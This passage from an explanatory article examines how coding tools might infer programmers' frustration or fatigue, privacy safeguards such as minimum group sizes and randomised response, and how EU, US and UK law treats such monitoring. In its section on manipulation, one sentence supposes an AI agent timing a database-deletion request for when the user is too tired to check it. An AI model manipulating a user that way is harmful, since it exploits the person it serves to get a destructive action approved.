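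The article also describes a study of remote workers on the freelancing site Upwork. When top performers were allowed to switch off monitoring software without being told why, their productivity fell by nearly 20%. It didn't fall when they were told they had earned the freedom through good work.

Openness about monitoring seems to help in general. Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that workers had more positive attitudes when organisations monitored them more transparently and less invasively. An employer that wants to know whether people are frustrated can also ask them. Alongside Smart Reports, Anthropic released surveys that show users short questions in its chat and Cowork products and give administrators the combined answers.

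Monitoring can also make the measurements less accurate. *It’s Always a Losing Game* (2024), which draws on ten interviews and nine work-related Reddit forums, found that workers associate surveillance with stress, lower productivity and a greater risk of discipline. It also examines how workers try to get around surveillance. Programmers who know that a manager counts angry prompts can stop swearing at the agent, and the count would then fall while their frustration stayed the same or grew.

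### Processing on the programmer's own computer

The most direct way to limit exposure is to keep the raw data on the developer's computer. An editor plug-in could compute dwell times, compare them with the developer's own baseline and suggest a break without sending anything to a server, so neither the vendor nor the employer would receive the keystrokes.

However, if the plug-in sends its conclusion about the user's state, it sends the most sensitive part of the data. A manager would learn more from "Frustrated at 23:15" with an email address attached than from a thousand unexplained key timings. An update could also change what the plug-in sends without most users noticing.

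Local processing can't protect a prompt that has to reach a language model on the vendor's server. Switching off telemetry also gives only partial protection. GitHub gets most of its Copilot metrics from the user's editor, but it also uses records from its own servers to identify active users whose editors send nothing. Those users still appear in the reports, with most of the details missing.

### Minimum group sizes

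A vendor can withhold figures for small groups. GitHub's *Team-level Copilot usage metrics now available via API* (2026) describes a report that assigns users to teams but leaves out teams with fewer than five Copilot users. The per-user report still shows the individual activity of those teams' members, so an administrator who knows who is on a team can add up their figures by hand.

Even with a minimum group size, an employer can also work out one person's count by subtracting one group's total from another's. Suppose a department of nine people has 31 flagged sessions, and a group containing eight of them has 24. Both groups are large enough for their totals to be published, but the difference shows that the ninth person had seven flagged sessions.

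Readers can also deduce a withheld category from the published ones. Anthropic Insights, a system in which Claude answers fixed questions about a sample of conversations, withholds any result that covers too few users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example of how this can fail. If 70 of 100 conversations show "low" frustration and 29 show "medium", the remaining one must be "high", even though the system withheld that category.

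Anthropic doesn't treat such a recovered count as a privacy harm unless it exposes an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That is sensible when the results go to outside researchers, who don't know whose conversation it was. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. But Anthropic's threat model assumes an outsider with public information. A manager knows who was on call on Tuesday and who was assigned the broken build, so the same leftover conversation could be easy to trace to a person.

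A minimum group size doesn't protect individuals when everyone in the group has the same result. If all five members of a team had a frustrated session, an employer who sees the total can tell that each of them did.

Anthropic also warns in the appendix that if a question makes Claude judge every conversation, Claude will give an answer even when there is little evidence for one in the text. It recommends including an option such as "nothing notable". Without that option, a manager who asks what annoyed people in each session may get a list of annoyances attributed to people who were content.

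### Short retention and altered timings

Deleting data early limits what a leak can expose and what a company can reuse later. If Meta had deleted its recordings after a day, far less data would have been readable in June. When an organisation uses Anthropic's zero-data-retention option, Smart Reports also leave out Claude Code.

Deletion can't undo decisions already made from the data, and copies may remain after the original is gone. For example, users can download a Smart Report with its session lists intact. Short retention also conflicts with the need for a personal baseline, which takes weeks to build. A plug-in can reduce this conflict by keeping only three running totals for each measure: the number of typing windows, the sum of their averages and the sum of the squared averages. These are enough to calculate the mean and standard deviation for a z-score, so the plug-in can delete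 the keystrokes once it has updated the totals.

Adding random errors to the recorded times makes individual keystrokes less informative. Its effect depends on what an analyst computes. Suppose the plug-in adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 50 ms to every key press and release:

- **Typing speed** survives almost untouched. The average interval over 101 key presses depends only on the first and last times, so the errors in between cancel out. The remaining error is about 0.7 ms, compared with the 11 ms slowdown after two short nights.
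- **Dwell time** is better protected at first. Over 100 keystrokes, the average is off by about 7 ms, more than three times the 2 ms difference between calm and highly aroused typing in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. After 10,000 keystrokes, the error shrinks to about 0.7 ms, and the difference could become visible again.

Altering timings would therefore hide a moment of agitation better than a week of fatigue. It does not hide the wording of prompts or a session still running at 00:50.

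### Randomised response

Randomised response protects a yes-or-no answer by deliberately making it unreliable. Suppose the program on the programmer's computer sends the true answer to "Was this session frustrating?" with 75% probability, and the opposite answer otherwise. Whoever receives a "yes" can't be sure it is true.

Differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy, measures this protection with a parameter called epsilon (*ε*). It is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which the true answer can change the probability of any message. Here, a "yes" arrives 75% of the time if the session was frustrating and 25% of the time if it wasn't:

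*ε* = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

A smaller value means more protection, and at zero the message reveals nothing. If 10% of sessions are frustrating, a "yes" raises the probability that the session was frustrating from 10% to 25%, the same as an alarm from the 75% accurate detector. If the program randomises that detector's output instead of a true answer, a "yes" raises the probability only to about 16%.

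The company can still estimate the overall rate with the group-rate correction, because it knows how often the program reports a false answer. But it needs a larger sample to get the same precision. With 1,000 independent answers and a true rate of 10%, the margin of error grows from about 2 percentage points to about 6. With one answer from each member of a team of eight, the margin exceeds 60 points, so the method is useless for a team that small.

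Repeated reports weaken the protection. If someone is frustrated in every session for a week and the program sends five "yes" answers, each answer multiplies the odds of frustration by 3, so together they multiply the odds by 243. If a manager is deciding between "frustrated all week" and "calm all week" and initially gives frustration a 10% probability, the five answers raise it to 96%. The program could avoid this by sending the same random answer all week, but it would then be slow to register changes.

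The programmer's computer also has to randomise the answer before sending it, because a vendor that adds the noise afterwards has already received the true answer. Randomising protects only that answer, so if the employer also has the transcript, a manager can still read the swear word in it.

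## Which uses the law permits

The EU AI Act's ban on using AI to infer emotions at work has applied since 2 February 2025. Under the Act's definitions, an employer may not use AI to infer frustration from programmers' typing rhythm, but it probably may infer frustration from what they write to a coding agent. It may also look for signs of fatigue in their typing, although that signal is weak too. Other laws restrict some of the uses the ban doesn't cover.

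### The elements of the workplace ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans selling, introducing or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission published guidelines on the Act's bans in February 2025. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

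The ban covers only AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, one of the introductory notes that courts use to interpret the law's articles, excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A classifier trained on labelled typing is clearly an AI system. A fixed keyword list like the one in Claude Code probably isn't, because people chose every word and the program only checks whether one occurs. This argument is weaker if the coding agent's language model then acts on the match, since the list becomes part of a larger system that does infer.

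A rule might flag anyone whose flight time is 1.5 standard deviations above their usual average. A person writes this rule, but the program calculates the average from data. The Commission's separate guidelines on the definition also exclude some simple statistical predictions. An employer might therefore choose a cruder detector and argue that the ban doesn't cover it, though it would probably make more mistakes. A court could well reject that argument, but none has settled the question.

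The system must also infer an emotion. Recital 18 lists eleven examples, including anger, sadness and satisfaction. Frustration isn't among them, but the list is open-ended, and the Commission favours a broad reading. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown, unless the system infers an emotion from it. By analogy, a program that only logs 14 backspaces is not doing emotion recognition, but it does infer an emotion if it uses them to classify the programmer as annoyed.

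Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and Recital 44 uses similar wording to explain the ban. The Commission therefore interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. The Danish Agency for Digital Government, which supervises the bans in Denmark, interprets it the same way in *Forbudt brug af AI*.

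The Commission reads "workplace" broadly, so a programmer who uses an employer's coding tool at home after midnight is probably covered. The vendor's position is less clear. Under the guidelines, a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. A programmer who uses a coding assistant at work is both the vendor's user and someone else's employee, and the call centre example doesn't show which matters more.

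### Why fatigue is treated differently

Recital 18 mentions systems that detect fatigue in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. A ban that covered such systems would be hard to defend, but tired programmers rarely endanger anyone.

The reasons for the ban apply to fatigue detection in coding tools almost as well as to frustration detection. According to Recital 44, emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and within one person. Emotion detectors are unreliable and generalise poorly, and employers have power over the people they may misjudge. Typing is also an unreliable sign of fatigue, and someone wrongly flagged as tired could lose a promotion just as easily as someone wrongly flagged as frustrated.

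Researchers can check fatigue estimates against hours awake and reaction times, whereas frustration labels rest mainly on self-reports. This supports treating fatigue detection more favourably than frustration detection, but only for fatigue detectors that have been tested this way.

A score can measure more than its name suggests. Suppose a company sells a "workload" detector trained to predict the overall NASA-TLX score. In the example at the beginning, the programmer's frustration rating contributed 340 of the 1,015 weighted points, about a third of the total. A model that predicts such scores is partly predicting frustration, even though workload itself is not an emotion.

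Recital 18 doesn't mention stress either, but the Commission's guidelines treat general monitoring of stress at work as prohibited. A "fatigue" detector that mostly responds to stress could therefore fall under the ban.

### Why typing is biometric and text isn't

Article 3(34) of the AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a similar definition but adds that the data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act has no such condition, so a typing detector can fall under the ban even if it can't tell two programmers apart.

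The Commission gives the way someone types (keystrokes) as an example of biometric data, but says that inferring emotions from written text does not use biometric data. Its example of such inference is a system that analyses the tone of an article, which is quite different from an employer analysing an employee's messages.

If the ban is mainly meant to stop unreliable inferences, there is some reason to exempt text from it, because people sometimes state their feelings outright in a prompt, which they can't do through typing rhythm. But language models' estimates agreed only weakly with users' own ratings, so using text doesn't make the inference reliable.

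If the purpose is to protect employees from their employer's power, the exclusion is harder to justify, because a manager learns more from "wtf, that's the wrong file again" than from a flight time of 185 ms. People choose their words but can't easily control their typing rhythm, which could be a reason to keep the distinction. However, programmers write prompts to get code fixed, and few would expect their employer to analyse them for mood.

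Many signals in coding tools, such as refusing an edit, are neither typing rhythm nor text. A single refusal is behaviour, but hardly a behavioural characteristic of a person. A profile built up over months of how quickly someone usually refuses, interrupts and retries is closer to one. The guidelines do not settle where the boundary lies.

### Five cases

The table applies the Commission's reading to five AI systems that an employer might use on its programmers.

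| System | Emotion? | Biometric data? | Result under the ban | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration from typing rhythm | Yes | Yes | Prohibited | Whether very simple statistical rules count as AI |
| Fatigue from typing rhythm | No, a physical state | Yes | Permitted | Whether the detector really measures fatigue or partly stress |
| Frustration from prompt text | Yes | No | Probably permitted | Whether the limit to biometric data holds; Italy's regulator has cited the ban in a case about text |
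| Frustration from text combined with keystroke timing | Yes | Yes, the timing | Prohibited | Whether message timestamps alone would count |
| Burnout detection offered as wellbeing | Probably, in the Commission's view | Depends on the signals | Prohibited if it uses typing rhythm | Whether a text-only version is permitted |

An estimate that combines text with keystroke timing falls under the ban, because it infers an emotion partly from biometric data. Nothing in the Act suggests that giving the timing a small weight would avoid the ban. An employer that wants to rely on the exclusion for text would have to leave out the keystroke data.

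The Commission reads the exception for medical and safety purposes narrowly. It says the exception doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or systems that detect burnout or depression at work, so offering burnout detection as a wellbeing service doesn't make its purpose medical. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing bugs wouldn't normally qualify. Monitoring someone who controls dangerous machinery would be more likely to qualify.

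Read literally, the ban applies even if no manager sees the estimate, so it would stop a workplace coding assistant from shortening its answers because someone's typing suggested frustration. The Commission's guidelines, however, allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion. A plug-in that keeps its estimate on the programmer's computer has a similar safeguard, but the example concerns training, so a vendor can't be sure that it extends to everyday assistance.

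### The Myndoor warning

The case closest to prompt analysis concerns Myndoor, a company near Milan. Its plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams uses AI to estimate employees' stress from the text of their messages. Employers buy it, and each employee decides whether to switch it on. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, examined the plug-in in its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026).

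Employers could not see individual results but could request a weekly report on their workforce's overall stress levels. Myndoor generated the report only if at least ten employees were using the plug-in. Only one employer had received it, and that employer had no information it could use to identify anyone. The Garante therefore found no proven violation and imposed no fine.

The regulator nevertheless warned Myndoor that future reports would probably break the law, because an employer might be able to work out who was in the group, depending on its size and staff. It told the company to prevent employers from learning the information even indirectly. The regulator did not consider a minimum group size sufficient, which matters for any tool that gives employers statistics on their employees' moods.

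The Garante relied mainly on Italian law, which forbids employers to collect information that isn't relevant to a person's work. It counts employees' emotional state as such information. It also rejected "preventive medicine" as a purpose for an employer, because that role belongs to the company doctor.

The Garante also cites the AI Act's workplace ban in its reasoning, without discussing whether written messages are biometric data. According to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026), the Garante warned that the reports would probably violate the AI Act as well as the GDPR. But the formal warning lists only provisions of the GDPR and the Italian privacy code. The decision is therefore evidence that a regulator may apply the ban to text, but not a ruling that the ban covers it.

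### Manipulation of tired or frustrated users

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Another sheet in Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI* series summarises the conditions: the system uses such a technique, the person does something they would not otherwise have done, and significant harm results. The Act itself requires only that such harm be reasonably likely, and it can cover distortion that nobody intended.

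The ban requires significant harm, so it is much narrower than the philosophical accounts of manipulation. An upgrade offer timed for when a programmer is annoyed might cost them $20, which is unlikely to count as significant harm. An agent that delays a request to delete database tables until the user is too tired to check it could cause serious loss, so it is more likely to fall under the ban.

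Article 5(1)(b) separately bans the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, as a third sheet in the *Forbudt brug af AI* series explains. It therefore doesn't cover a programmer who is merely tired.

### Duties that apply to permitted systems

A detector outside the workplace ban can still be "high-risk" under Annex III of the Act, which covers emotion recognition systems and AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, documentation and human oversight, and employers must inform workers before using such a system on them.

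These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the areas with a later deadline. The dates are now:

| Rule | Relevance to coding tools | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | Frustration from typing at work; harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duty in Article 50(3) | Telling people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them | 2 August 2026 |
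| High-risk duties under Annex III | Emotion recognition outside the ban; AI that monitors or evaluates workers | 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* |

The definition of emotion recognition leaves a gap in the transparency duty. A company that estimates frustration from prompt text alone isn't using biometric data, so Article 50(3) doesn't require it to tell anyone. Nor does the article require disclosure when a company estimates fatigue from typing. From December 2027, however, an employer that uses either system to evaluate staff will have to inform them under the high-risk rules.

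Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Anthropic, for example, tells organisations not to evaluate individuals with Smart Reports. An employer that used a general-purpose reporting tool to evaluate individuals could take on the legal duties of a provider, because Article 25 covers organisations that make a system high-risk by changing its purpose.

Breaking a ban in Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same maximum for the newest ban, which covers AI-generated intimate images.

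Regulators have only begun to enforce the bans. Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen completed its first inspections, which included telemarketing, in September (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

### Privacy law and the Budapest Bank decision

The GDPR applies to both typing data and text if they relate to an identifiable person. An employer needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, and may use only the data that purpose requires. It must tell employees about the analysis and, if the use is high-risk, assess the risks beforehand. Consent is rarely a sound basis at work because employees may fear the consequences of refusing.

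Typing rhythm is specially protected as biometric data only when an organisation uses it to identify people uniquely, which a frustration detector doesn't need to do. An estimate of burnout is likely to be health data, which has the same protection. It is less clear whether an estimate of a single evening's tiredness counts as health data.

Hungary's data protection authority applied the GDPR to emotion detection in a 2022 case about Budapest Bank, before the AI Act existed. The bank used AI to search recordings of customer service calls for keywords and estimate the speakers' emotional state. It used the results to choose dissatisfied customers to call back and to monitor the quality of employees' work.

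For its legal basis, the bank relied on its legitimate interests in keeping customers and improving efficiency. This basis requires an organisation to weigh its interests against people's rights, and the authority found that the bank had not done so properly. Callers didn't know about the emotion analysis and had no effective way to object. The bank hadn't dealt with the high risks its own assessment had identified. The authority fined it 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

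A company that analyses prompts could fail for the same reasons, even though the AI Act allows it to use text. If it keeps prompts to fix software faults and later uses them to rank employees by how often they sound angry, the ranking is a new purpose that it would have to justify separately.

Intensive monitoring can also break the GDPR even if it doesn't detect emotions. France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million for the way it monitored workers. France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million in December 2025, PPC Land reports. Denmark's data protection authority made new technologies for monitoring and control a priority for 2026, according to NJORD Law Firm's *The Danish Data Protection Agency Steps Up Supervision of Employee Monitoring*.

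Freelancers who find work through digital labour platforms have stronger protection. The EU's Platform Work Directive forbids the platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state. It makes no exception for text. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the rule into national law.

### California's ban and other US rules

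California has adopted a ban, effective 1 January 2027, on employers using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. The ban doesn't depend on biometric data. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) defines these tools to include systems that collect employees' communications, actions or behaviour, so the ban would cover inferring frustration from prompt text or typing.

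In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, a California Assembly committee called this kind of inference one of several "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable practices". That criticism applies equally to inference from text and typing, so California's rule fits its stated purpose better than the EU's does.

Three questions remain open:

- **Fatigue.** The law does not define "emotional state". Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) describes its targets as including tools that measure whether someone is tired, but this is a consultancy's reading, and tiredness isn't obviously an emotional state.
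- **Keyword lists.** As in the EU, AI means a system that infers how to generate outputs, so a fixed list may fall outside the law.
- **Safety.** Employers may use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. A court could read this as an exception for safety or only as a reminder that other tools remain legal. The earlier version clearly did not allow emotion inference for safety.

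The law binds employers, so it doesn't stop a vendor from counting irritated messages from its customers' staff to improve its product. An employer that used those counts to monitor its staff could break the law.

The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) notes that the total depends on how courts count violations. If an employer runs a detector on 200 programmers for 20 working days, the maximum is $100,000 if courts count one violation per programmer, or $2 million if they count one per programmer per day.

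No US federal statute specifically bans inferring employees' emotions, but some laws apply indirectly. Federal wiretap law restricts the interception of electronic communications but allows it with one party's consent, which employers can often obtain through their computer-use policies. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows medical examinations of current employees only when they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. A test designed to reveal depression might count as a medical examination, but a test for momentary annoyance probably wouldn't.

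Federal labour law protects employees who organise. In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board proposed using that law against intrusive electronic monitoring, but a successor withdrew the memo in 2025.

State biometric laws differ on typing. California's consumer privacy law, which also covers employees of larger businesses, counts keystroke patterns or rhythms as biometric information if they contain identifying information. The Illinois biometric privacy law, under which individuals can sue, covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eyes, hands or face, but not typing rhythm. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to notify employees of electronic monitoring, but this requirement doesn't restrict what employers infer from the records.

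### Guidance in the United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act's workplace ban, but under its version of the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring and must show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warned in 2022 that emotion analysis technologies were immature and might never work. It said it had not yet seen one that met data protection requirements. The warning covered sentiment analysis as well as analysis of facial movements and heartbeats, so the ICO did not make the distinction between text and biometric data that the Commission later made.

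The UK Information Commissioner's Office's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers covers keystroke monitoring and applies to people who work at home. Under the guidance, employers should inform workers, choose the least intrusive method, and assess the risks before any monitoring that is likely to endanger workers' rights. This would make a frustration detector hard to justify if a short survey could provide the same information.

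The ICO has acted against biometric monitoring of a different kind. In February 2024, it ordered Serco Leisure and associated organisations to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The organisations had not shown that these methods were necessary when staff could use cards or fobs, and had not offered staff a clear alternative.
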